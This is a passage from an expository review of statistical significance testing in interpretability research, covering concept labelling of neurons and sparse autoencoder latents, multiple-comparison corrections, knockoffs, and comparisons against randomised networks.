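The larger model's advantage doesn't depend on the cutoff, because its F1 was higher for over 400 of the concepts, by 0.25 on average. The coverage figures carry over less well to other setups. Simon and Zou matched 33% of their concepts with the same 8-million-parameter model, using other SAEs and a slightly different list of concepts. Coverage also varied by type of concept. The larger model's latents matched about 76% of the protein domains in the narrower biological sense, but only about 15% of short motifs.

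*ProtSAE* avoids the matching step for the concepts it covers. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, assign some latents to chosen concepts in advance and use the annotations during training to make them follow those concepts. This should help with split concepts, because each concept gets a latent of its own. But a high F1 is then partly a result of the training, so it is weaker evidence that an SAE would find the concept without help. (A value of 0.5 appears in their method too, as the predicted probability above which a concept counts as present. It has no connection to the F1 cutoff.)

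The two studies of Boltz-1 replace the 0.5 cutoff with a comparison against chance. Jedryszek and colleagues shift the labels along the sequence, so that annotated stretches keep their length but no longer line up with the activations. They then repeat the whole search for the best component and subtract the F1 for the shifted labels from the F1 for the real ones. Because both searches try the same number of components, the subtraction corrects for high scores found by luck without setting aside half of the proteins. They warn that picking the best of many components can still inflate scores for rare concepts.

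Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as interpretable if its best F1 exceeds a shuffled-label baseline by more than 0.05. This is a much weaker requirement than an F1 of 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.5 would mostly have selected amino acid detectors, the kind of latent that also appears in a shuffled model. In the trunk, the best latents had an average F1 of 0.84 for amino acid types and 0.67 for helices, strands and coils, but only 0.21 for Swiss-Prot's functional annotations. The lower cutoff admits functional latents, but a latent can pass it with an F1 of 0.06, which suggests a link to an annotation but is far too low to justify using that annotation as the latent's label.

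## P-values for neuron labels, with and without correction

Researchers chose the cutoffs of 0.04, 0.8 and 0.5 by hand. In a significance test, a researcher instead chooses an acceptable risk of a false positive and calculates the cutoff from the null distribution. The cutoff depends on the null hypothesis and on the number of tests the researcher corrects for.

### INVERT and its p-value

Network Dissection's labels often have a small IoU, so a reader may wonder whether they are random. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with INVERT, a labelling method for image networks that attaches a p-value to each label. INVERT only requires data on whether each image contains a concept, not where the concept appears.

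INVERT averages a unit's activations over each image and uses AUROC as the association score. It then looks for the label with the highest AUROC:

1. Score every concept and its negation, and keep the best few.
2. Join each of these to every concept and negation with AND or OR, score the results, and again keep the best few.
3. Repeat until the label has the chosen length, such as "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck".

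The p-value comes from the Mann-Whitney test, which asks whether one group of values tends to rank above another. For n₁ images with the concept and n₀ without it, the test's statistic is U = AUROC × n₁ × n₀. (INVERT's own formula gives tied pairs no credit instead of half.) If the unit is unrelated to the concept and the images are independent, AUROC centres on 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀) )

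Bykov and colleagues use a two-sided significance level of 0.05. They define the test for one given concept, so the p-value doesn't account for the search that found the label.

### What the search does to the cutoff

Suppose 100 images contain a concept and 10,000 don't. The AUROC of a neuron unrelated to the concept then has a standard deviation of 0.029 around 0.5, so an AUROC of about 0.557 is significant at the 5% level (two-sided) for a concept chosen in advance. If a researcher tries 1,000 concepts unrelated to the neuron, about 25 will score above 0.557 by chance, so the best one will almost certainly look significant. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests raises the cutoff to about 0.618.

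| Images with and without the concept | Cutoff for one concept | Cutoff for the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49,950 | 0.580 | 0.666 |
| 100 and 10,000 | 0.557 | 0.618 |
| 10,000 and 1,000,000 | 0.506 | 0.512 |

The first row matches a single class in the ImageNet images that Bykov and colleagues used. Their search was larger, with 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories. Finding a five-concept label while keeping the best three candidates at each step requires computing up to 73,650 scores, which would raise the cutoff in the first row to about 0.70. Strictly speaking, even that count is too low, because the search uses early scores to choose which combinations to try next.

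The correction would change few of the labels that Bykov and colleagues show. For one unit in a ResNet18, they give three labels with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.82. The last label applies to 1.6% of the images, or about 800, and its AUROC is roughly 31 standard deviations above 0.5.

Correction matters more for labels that fit very few images. If a combination of concepts occurs in only one of 10,000 images, an unrelated unit's AUROC is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of 1,000 such combinations will score about 0.999. Its uncorrected p-value is about 0.002, which looks convincing but is 40 times the Bonferroni limit of 0.00005.

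Some of INVERT's labels may be of this kind. In one layer of a ResNet18, allowing two concepts instead of one raised the average AUROC from 0.896 to 0.997, while the average IoU fell from 0.006 to 0.002. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the search favours narrow labels and offer a setting that requires a label to cover a minimum share of the images.

### Significant but weak, or significant but wrong

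A label that passes the corrected cutoff can still be a poor description. For example, a label could have an AUROC of 0.618 on 100 images that contain the concept and 10,000 that don't. If activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a threshold that 100 of the images without the concept exceed is exceeded by only about three of the images with it. About 3% of the images above that threshold therefore contain the concept, compared with 1% of all images. AUROC failed one of Oikarinen and colleagues' label tests because of this same leniency towards rare concepts.

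A label can also have a high score and still be wrong. INVERT labelled one ResNet18 unit "African chameleon", and the label was significant at the 0.05 level. Bykov and colleagues then added 100 images with watermarks, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, and the unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. The first p-value came from comparing "African chameleon" with no association, so it couldn't show that a better label was missing from the list.

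INVERT's choice of labels is better supported than its p-values. Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output units of three ImageNet classifiers, where each unit's correct label is known. INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the units, while Network Dissection did so for about 19%. However, Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because it had to use rectangles around the objects instead of their outlines.

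### Correcting for every neuron and concept

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* does correct for its search. The study looks for neurons in TabPFN that respond to a single concept. TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables of data, which here describe emergency patients, and the concepts are diagnostic codes. The study examined 2,304 neurons in each of four prediction tasks.

It measures association by mutual information, which is how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. Two scores follow from it:

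surprisal = −ln(share of neurons with at least as much mutual information with the concept)

selectivity = surprisal for this concept ÷ sum of the neuron's surprisals for all concepts

The null hypothesis is that the associations are exchangeable, meaning that no neuron is systematically more associated with one concept than another, and no concept with one neuron than another. The p-value for surprisal is the share of neurons in the first formula. For selectivity with C concepts, it is (1 − selectivity)^(C − 1). The study multiplies the smaller of the two p-values by 2 × N × C, where N is the number of neurons. This Bonferroni correction covers both p-values for every pair of neuron and concept within one task.

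For each task, the study reports the neuron and concept with the best combination of the two scores. The ranks below follow from the published surprisals.

| Task | Concept | Neuron's rank for the concept | Selectivity | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
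| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are significant. The correction doesn't cover the choice among four tasks, but multiplying the p-values by four would leave both below 0.05.

The surprisal test alone can never give a significant result after correction. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/N, for the top-ranked neuron, and the correction multiplies this by 2 × N × C, giving 2C, which is always above 1. The fourth neuron in the table therefore fails this test despite ranking first for its concept. The study acknowledges that selectivity effectively decides the outcome.

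The published p-values imply 16 to 20 concepts per task. With 18 concepts, a neuron needs a selectivity of about 0.57 to pass. Unlike the AUROC cutoffs above, this cutoff doesn't fall as the number of patients grows, because its formula contains only the numbers of neurons and concepts.

The weak point is the null hypothesis, which assumes that neurons are independent of one another and that concepts are too, even though neurons in neighbouring layers often behave alike and diagnostic codes are related. The study lists both problems among its limitations. It also concludes that none of the neurons responds almost exclusively to one concept, since the highest selectivity was 0.73.

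### Testing a label on fresh images

A researcher can avoid correcting for a huge search by testing only the chosen label on new data. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, did this for a 64-neuron layer of a network that recognises scenes. Their method, concept induction, uses logical reasoning over about two million categories from Wikipedia to look for a label that fits the images that strongly activate a neuron but not those that barely activate it.

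The method produced labels for 50 of the 64 neurons, and the other 14 were never active. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and used 80% of the results for a first check. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron, a cutoff they call "somewhat arbitrary". They used the other 20% of the search results for a Mann-Whitney test against images found for the other confirmed labels.

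Only 20 of the 50 labels passed the first check, which used new images, although all 50 had classified at least 96% of the original examples correctly. The label "paper towels, jar" had been right for 99.9% of them, but none of the 87 new images activated its neuron.

Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 had p below 0.05 in the second test. These p-values are uncorrected, but there are now only 20 tests rather than millions. A Bonferroni correction would leave 17 labels, while the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% would keep all 19.

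The 80% rule has the same blind side as recall, because it ignores how often other images activate the neuron. "Central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, passed with 96% of its own images, but 85% of the other images activated the neuron too. The Mann-Whitney test looks at the strength of the activations and found a clear difference, with a median of 8.1 for central reservations and 3.6 for other images. The published z-score implies an AUROC of about 0.78. (The paper defines an active neuron as one above 80% of its maximum, but its figures fit a threshold near zero much better.)

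"Slope" is a weaker case. Its p-value is 0.021, but its z-score corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60. With 35 images of slopes, the test could detect a small difference, but a difference that small isn't enough to call the neuron a slope detector.

Dalal and colleagues also tested labels from two other methods. All eight confirmed labels from CLIP-Dissect were significant, and so were 25 of the 27 from GPT-4. The GPT-4 count should probably be 26, because the table lists a p-value of 0.164 for one of the two failures, but its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to 0.016.

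### Testing groups of neurons

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) applied significance tests to clusters of neurons in image classifiers. They grouped neurons with strong connections or correlated activations, then compared each cluster with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Their measures included how much accuracy the network lost without the cluster and how strongly a single artificial image could activate the whole cluster.

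With only 19 random sets, even a cluster that beats them all has a p-value of 1 in 20, so no single cluster could survive a correction for many tests. Hod and colleagues instead combined the results for all n clusters in a network:

Fisher statistic = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the cluster's percentile among the random sets, with low values for the most important or coherent clusters. The statistic would average 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random sets. This gave them one p-value for each combination of network type, clustering method and measure, and they applied Benjamini-Hochberg to these at 5%.

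Accuracy losses and responses to artificial images were both significantly higher than expected by chance. Clusters showed almost no sign of specialising in particular classes. Each conclusion applies to a network's clusters as a group, so we can't tell from a significant result which clusters are special.

A few outstanding clusters can produce a high Fisher statistic, and so a low p-value, even if the others are unremarkable, because the logarithm gives most weight to the lowest percentiles. Hod and colleagues therefore also reported an effect measure, for which 1 means no difference from random sets. In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one clustering method had a Fisher statistic of 1.50 for accuracy loss but an effect measure of only 0.68, which means that its average cluster mattered less than a random set.

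### Comparing scores with random tokens

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, recognise repeated stretches in a protein. They selected about 3,400 and 3,500 neurons that seemed to matter for the task, then labelled each with the concept that had the highest AUROC. The concepts were the 20 amino acids, groups of similar amino acids, and membership of a repeated stretch. They report that almost all neurons scored far above random. For some later analyses, they kept only neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.75.

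A simple control for this kind of search is to replace each concept's tokens with an equal number of randomly sampled tokens and search for the best match again. Repeating the search accounts for the number of concepts, but the control is very easy to beat when there are many tokens. With 5,000 random tokens per concept out of 100,000, the null standard deviation is about 0.004, and the best of 100 random concepts would typically score only 0.51.

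The cutoff of 0.75 is much stricter. A neuron reaches it if it responds more strongly to half of a concept's tokens than to all tokens outside the concept, and responds to the other half as it does to those outside tokens. For example, a neuron that responds only to valine would score about 0.75 for the group "valine or isoleucine" if the two were equally common. A comparison with random tokens can show that a neuron's activity is related to the concept, but showing that the label is the right one requires a comparison with other plausible concepts.

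### How random labels score

Unlike fixed cutoffs, p-values take the number of images into account. An IoU of 0.04 or an AUROC of 0.6 can be strong evidence of a link for a common concept but weak evidence for one that occurs in five images. Correcting p-values also requires researchers to state how many labels they tried. This makes p-values a useful first filter, especially for rare concepts.

However, the usual null hypothesis is often too easy to reject. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested labels by generating 50 images from each one and comparing the unit's activations on these with its activations on ordinary photographs. In the first test, on output units of four ImageNet classifiers, correct labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49.

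Those averages are close to 0.5, as expected, but the scores for random labels had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23, compared with the roughly 0.04 that the Mann-Whitney formula predicts for 50 images. If the random scores roughly follow a normal curve with a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.21, about 30% of them exceed the single-test cutoff of 0.58, and about 40% would be significant in the opposite direction.

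Most of these results wouldn't be due to chance. Images of one class resemble each other, so a unit tends to respond to all of them a little more or less than to the average photograph. A unit for one dog breed will respond more strongly to almost any other breed than to a teapot. The hypothesis of no association is false for most pairs of unit and class, so a test with enough images will reject it.

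A more useful null distribution is the set of scores that the same units get for random labels. By the same rough calculation, a label would need an AUROC of about 0.82 to beat 95% of them. When Kopf and colleagues tested INVERT's labels on hidden units, the average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for five of the six networks, but only 0.73 for DINO ViT-S/8. An average DINO label would therefore be highly significant in a Mann-Whitney test but fall below the 0.82 cutoff, though the comparison is approximate because the random scores come from output units.

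## Knockoffs: limiting false discoveries among sentiment latents

The tests so far consider one component at a time. But latents overlap, so one can correlate with a label only because it resembles another that carries the information. The *knockoffs* method, introduced by Barber and Candès in 2015, tests whether a latent adds anything to what the other latents reveal about the label. It also uses the data to set a cutoff that meets a target false discovery rate (FDR). Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar's *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses knockoffs to look for latents that indicate whether a film review is positive or negative.

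### A synthetic copy of every latent

The data form a table with one row per sentence and one column per latent, plus a label for each sentence. The researcher adds a synthetic copy of every column. The copies must meet two conditions:

1. Swapping any set of latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The copy of latent A must therefore correlate with latent B exactly as A does.
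2. Given the original latents, the copies carry no further information about the label. Generating them without looking at the labels ensures this.

A latent's copy can still correlate with the sentiment label. If latent B tracks sentiment and latent A resembles B, then A's copy also resembles B and so correlates with sentiment. The copy is a fair control because any correlation that comes from A's resemblance to its neighbours also appears in the copy.

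The researcher then fits one model that predicts the label from all the latents and copies together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. If βⱼ is the coefficient of latent j and β̃ⱼ is that of its copy, the score is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a latent adds no information beyond what the other latents provide, it is no more useful to the model than its copy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. An informative latent tends to have a positive W. For any value t, about as many uninformative latents should have a W of at least t as have a W of −t or lower. The number of latents at or below −t therefore estimates the number of false positives at or above t. This estimate tends to be slightly high, because an informative latent can occasionally have a negative W too.

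The knockoff+ rule picks the smallest t, among the absolute values of W in the data, for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target FDR. The added 1 is needed for the guarantee to hold in samples of any size. It also means that at q = 0.1 the rule selects either no latents or at least ten, because 1/9 is already above 0.1. If only five latents carry information about a label, the rule will usually find none of them.

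### 129 latents above 0.158

Enkhbayar studied an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences from SST-2, each labeled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations between latents reliably requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation and set a target FDR of 0.1.

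W ranged from −0.445 to 1.553 and was positive for 332 of the 512 latents. The rule set the cutoff at 0.158, and 129 latents reached it.

Enkhbayar doesn't report the number of latents, N, that had a W of −0.158 or lower, but the rule requires (1 + N)/129 to be at most 0.1, so N is at most 11.

Unless some latents tie, N must be exactly 11. The cutoff is the smallest that meets the target, so lowering it to include the next latent must push the ratio above 0.1. If that latent had a positive W, the ratio would be at most 12/130, which is still below 0.1. The latent must therefore have a negative W, and (2 + N)/129 must exceed 0.1, which requires N to be at least 11. The estimated FDR at the cutoff is 12/129, or 9.3%. With a cutoff just above zero, it could have been as high as 55%.

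If the copies are adequate, 129 latents on the positive side and 11 on the negative side are strong evidence that many of these latents carry information about sentiment. An uninformative latent can get a negative W by luck, and the rule relies on this, so the 11 don't need Enkhbayar's suggested explanation that latents with strongly negative values are "actively misleading".

The FDR is an average over repetitions, so a 10% target does not guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 latents are false positives, contrary to what Enkhbayar suggests. For example, a procedure that produces no false positives in half of its runs and 20% in the other half has an FDR of 10%. The knockoff copies are also random, and all the results come from one random seed. Repeating the procedure with other seeds would show which of the 129 latents it selects consistently.

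### Two near-duplicate latents

A plain correlation and a knockoff test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same latent. Suppose latent A has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and latent B is related to the label only through its correlation with A. The last two columns give each latent's partial correlation with the label, which is the correlation left after removing everything the other latent predicts linearly.

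| Correlation between A and B | A and label | B and label | A and label, given B | B and label, given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 |

With 4,096 sentences, the null standard deviation is about 0.016, so a test of plain correlations finds both links in every row. A knockoff test should reject B, but A becomes harder to detect as the two latents grow more alike. If they were identical, neither would add information about the label beyond what the other provides, so selecting either would count as a false positive even though both track the label.

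The more useful answer depends on the purpose. Plain correlation is better for labeling B, because "sentiment" describes B almost as well as it describes A. For a short list of latents without redundancy, it is better to ask what each one adds to the others. When latents divide a concept between them, each is active where the others aren't, so each adds information even if its own correlation is low.

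Near-duplicates can also make every other latent harder to detect. Enkhbayar uses a single number s to set how closely all the copies match their originals. If all latents have a variance of 1, each has a correlation of 1 − s with its copy. The first condition limits s to at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is the variance along the most redundant direction. If one pair of latents has a correlation of 0.98, that eigenvalue is at most 0.02 and s is at most 0.04. All 512 copies would then have a correlation of at least 0.96 with their originals, so an informative latent would have little chance of standing out from its copy. Enkhbayar doesn't report the value of s.

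### Gaussian copies of sparse latents

The knockoff guarantee requires a correct model of the latents' joint distribution, but no assumption about how the label depends on the latents. Enkhbayar constructs each copy as a weighted mixture of the original latents plus normally distributed noise, which is correct if the latents jointly follow a normal distribution. SAE latents don't, because they are mostly zero and never negative.

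Latent 26371, which had the third-highest W, shows how large the mismatch can be. It was active on 5.2% of inputs and had an average activation of 0.161, so it averaged about 3.1 when active. A normally distributed latent with the same mean and variance would be negative at least 40% of the time. The actual copy contains part of the original, so its distribution falls between the original's and a normal one, but the added noise makes it almost never exactly zero. The latent and its copy are therefore easy to tell apart, which violates the first condition.

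An uninformative latent may then be more likely to have a positive W than a negative one, or the reverse. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract of *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, but claims in the introduction that the FDR guarantee holds whatever the distribution. Under this approximation, the procedure may or may not meet its 10% target. A simulation could test this by generating artificial labels from a known subset of the real latents, running the procedure and counting the false positives. Enkhbayar reports no such test.

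### Are the other 75% noise?

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry sentiment information and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because the rule limits false positives, not missed links. The published figures suggest, though not conclusively, that it missed some. Among the latents with a W between −0.158 and 0.158, 203 had a positive W and at most 169 had a negative one. If all of these latents were uninformative, the two counts should be about equal. The difference of at least 34 is nearly two standard deviations.

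The percentages also don't cover the 98.4% of latents that Enkhbayar left out. Dropping them without looking at the labels doesn't create false positives, but it changes what the test measures. Each latent only had to add information about the label beyond the other 511, so it could pass as a proxy for a rarer latent that was left out.

High activity is a questionable way to choose candidates. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which studies SAEs on two larger Pythia models, reports that ranking latents by how often they are active returned ones whose top token was "the". When latents were ranked by selectivity instead, the top tokens of the first twelve were rare, occurring only 3 to 29 times in held-out text.

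Enkhbayar supports the selection with a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.40, which is the average W of the selected latents divided by the average absolute W of the rest. But the rule selects latents for their high W, so taking the top 129 of 512 values from a normal distribution centred on zero would still give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79, the difference between the two groups' means in standard deviations, and calls it large and meaningful. The same selection from a normal distribution gives a d of about 2.7.

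A fair comparison would use held-out sentences. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* evaluates its latents on held-out text and doesn't count clearing the selection threshold as a finding.

The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% has a similar weakness, because it comes from the sentences used to train it. According to the results section, the classifier used all 1,024 latents and copies. An ordinary linear regression on 1,024 columns of random numbers would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 random labels in training. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression should reduce this kind of overfitting, but only new sentences could show by how much. (A figure caption attributes the same 77.4% to the selected latents alone, which would be more impressive.)

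Even a perfect knockoff test wouldn't show that Pythia-70M uses these latents, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, because the labels describe the sentences rather than the model's output. Guo and colleagues used a different importance measure and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select 39 latents for a task in which Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example to show the contrast, so it isn't evidence of how often such contrasts occur.

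### Limiting the number of false positives

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, proposes a procedure that doesn't need a model of the latents' distribution. He uses latents to find out how two groups of texts differ, for example survey answers from people who did or didn't read an expert's explanation of inflation. The draft of September 2026 has these steps:

1. Set aside 10% to 20% of the texts.
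2. Run the others through a language model with a ready-made SAE, and record whether each latent is active anywhere in each text.
3. For each latent, compare the share of texts that activate it in the two groups.
4. Choose a number k, and set the cutoff so that the probability of k or more false positives is at most 5%.
5. Have a language model describe the selected latents, and score the descriptions on the texts from step 1.

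Each text counts as one observation, so the dependence between tokens doesn't inflate the sample size. With k = 1, step 4 has the same aim as a Bonferroni correction. To find the cutoff by simulation, Carlson multiplies each text's deviations from the average by a random number, recomputes every comparison, and records the kth largest result. He repeats this many times and sets the cutoff at the value that this result exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions. He uses the same random number for all of a text's latents, which preserves the correlations between latents that a Bonferroni correction ignores.

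Carlson applied the procedure to data from four published experiments:

| Texts | Number of texts | Latents tested | Selected at k = 1 | Selected at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views on inflation, with or without an expert's explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Views on inflation, after news about inflation or tourism | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Guesses at why someone joined a campaign before or after reading an article | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
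| Work emails, with or without access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, a Bonferroni correction would have selected 97 latents, so accounting for the correlations added only nine latents at k = 1. Allowing a few errors added more. At k = 5, Carlson can be 95% confident that at most four of the selected latents are false positives, so at least 158 of the 162 in the first row and at least 13 of the 17 in the second should be true positives.

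He also shows how to use this to limit the share of false positives. For a limit of 10% with 95% confidence, the first experiment could add the next 13 latents, since 17 errors among 175 would still be under 10%. The second would have to return no latents, because four errors among 17 are too many. This limit holds in at least 95% of runs, whereas an FDR target limits the average share over all runs.

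Carlson proves the guarantee only in the limit of very large samples. The proof requires k to stay small and the fifth power of log(latents × texts) to become small relative to the number of texts. In the first experiment that power is about 820,000, but there are only 758 texts. Such conditions are often stricter than necessary, so the procedure may still work, but the proof alone gives little assurance for samples of this size. Carlson therefore recommends repeating the analysis with fake groups assigned at random, where every selected latent is a false positive. He reports that the error control seemed reliable in such tests for the third experiment.

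The procedure tests each latent separately, so near-duplicates can all pass. In the email experiment, three of the selected latents respond to "I hope this email finds you well". This does little harm if the aim is to describe how the texts differ, but the count of 128 latents overstates the number of separate findings. A knockoff test would probably have kept fewer of the three.

Carlson tests the descriptions much less strictly than the latents. He counts a latent as well interpreted if a language model, given only the description, predicts whether the latent is active with more than 75% accuracy on held-out texts. That accuracy depends on how often the latent is active. If it is active in 10% of the texts, a description that fits none of them is right 90% of the time. Carlson also defines precision and recall for descriptions, which would reveal this problem, but he reports only accuracy.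 Only about 35 held-out emails were available for scoring, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

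## Randomised networks: what a pipeline finds when nothing was learned

Carlson's fake groups and Enkhbayar's knockoffs guard against links that arise by chance. A link can pass both checks even if the network learned nothing, because a network with random weights still responds differently to different inputs. Researchers compare the result with the same analysis of a randomised network to find out how much of it comes from training.

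### A dead salmon and a random BERT

The best-known warning comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. They tested whether the signal rose during the photographs in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. At p below 0.001, 16 voxels counted as active, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

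Chance alone would produce about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to cluster, and a count of 16 is not surprising. No voxel remained after correction for multiple comparisons, even when the researchers allowed an error rate of 25%. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues also checked 490 brain-imaging studies from five journals in 2008 and found that about 29% hadn't reported corrected results.

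*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a 2018 language model, using random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. They reduced each layer to its principal components, the weighted mixtures of neurons that vary most between sentences. They then correlated every component in every layer with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and several correlations had p below 0.05.

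With 300 sentences, p is below 0.05 if the absolute correlation exceeds about 0.11, and 5% of unrelated components will pass. The paper doesn't give the number of components, but ten in each of BERT's 12 layers would make 120 tests and six expected false positives. A Bonferroni correction for 120 tests would raise the cutoff to about 0.20. (Each layer of BERT adds to the output of the one before, so a chance match in one layer will often reappear in the next, which can make it look like a consistent finding.)

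### When the association is real

The paper treats the original salmon result as a simple oversight that a correction fixes. Its own second result is harder to dismiss. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the label from a layer's activations in the random BERT. The probe did better than guessing on sentences it hadn't seen, so the activations contained some information about sentiment.

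Even in a random network, a component's average activation over a review depends on which words the review contains. Words like "awful" are more common in negative reviews, so the average can correlate with sentiment.

A simplified example shows how this affects a cutoff. Suppose each component is a random mixture of 1,000 word counts that vary equally and independently. Ten of the words have a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 with sentiment, and the others have none. Across such components, the true correlation with sentiment has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.2²) = 0.02.

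| Texts | Cutoff for p below 0.05 | Components that pass | Bonferroni cutoff, 120 tests | Components that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.11 | 6% | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.011 | 59% | 0.020 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 92% | 0.0035 | 86% |

With 300 texts, the correction removes nearly everything. With a million, most components of an untrained network pass it, and the correlations really exist.

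A minimum strength of 0.1 would exclude almost all of them, but it wouldn't help with methods that combine many weak signals. In this example, a probe using 768 such components, the width of a BERT layer, could reach a correlation of about 0.55 with sentiment with enough training data.

### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test, which works with any method that produces a score:

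1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the network's weights and apply the whole method again, including any training of probes.
3. Repeat step 2 with B different sets of random weights.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. That is low enough to test one score per network, but not to test components separately. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 neurons would require about 200,000 randomised networks.

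Recording only the best score in each randomised network takes less computation. A neuron in the trained network then passes at the 5% level if the best score equals or exceeds its own in at most four of 100 randomised networks. This accounts for the number of tests, as repeating the search with shifted labels did for Boltz-1.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each time:

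| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 IMDb sentences, BERT | Every layer does much better than guessing | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Far better than guessing even before the first layer | The last layers are significantly better |

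The sentiment result was not significant at the 5% level, meaning that for every layer of the trained BERT, at least five of the 100 randomised networks did as well or better. But each probe had 768 inputs and only about 900 training sentences, so it could easily overfit, which may have hidden part of the trained model's advantage. That advantage grew in later layers, so a larger sample might have made it significant.

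For the place-name test, the researchers kept Pythia's trained *embeddings*, the values it assigns to each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The test therefore shows that the later layers add something to the embeddings, but it doesn't count any geography that the embeddings learned.

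### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for SAE latents, in a study since revised as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
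- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh noise each time the token occurred.

A given word always has the same embedding in the three randomised versions but not in the control, so an SAE gets no consistent input from the control.

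For each SAE, Heap and colleagues had a language model explain 100 randomly chosen latents. They then showed it text with some tokens marked and asked whether the marked tokens fitted the explanation. They scored the answers with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

The randomised models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. This held across model sizes and when the SAEs had ten times as much training data. In the largest model, the trained version's scores fell in the later layers. An explanation score therefore can't be used as a cutoff for deciding whether a latent reflects something the model learned.

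The example latents suggest why the scores are so similar. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent is active on "papers" and another on "trainers". Single-word latents like these are easy to explain, and an SAE can find them in any network that treats each word consistently. In the trained model, one latent is active on "Development" and "Authority" in text about economic development.

To check this more systematically, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations were spread across tokens. In the trained model the spread grew with depth, while in the randomised models most latents stayed tied to one token or a few. Within the randomised models, latents that responded to many tokens scored worse. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations. The average score does not show this difference, because a latent for a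 single word can score as high as one for an abstract topic.

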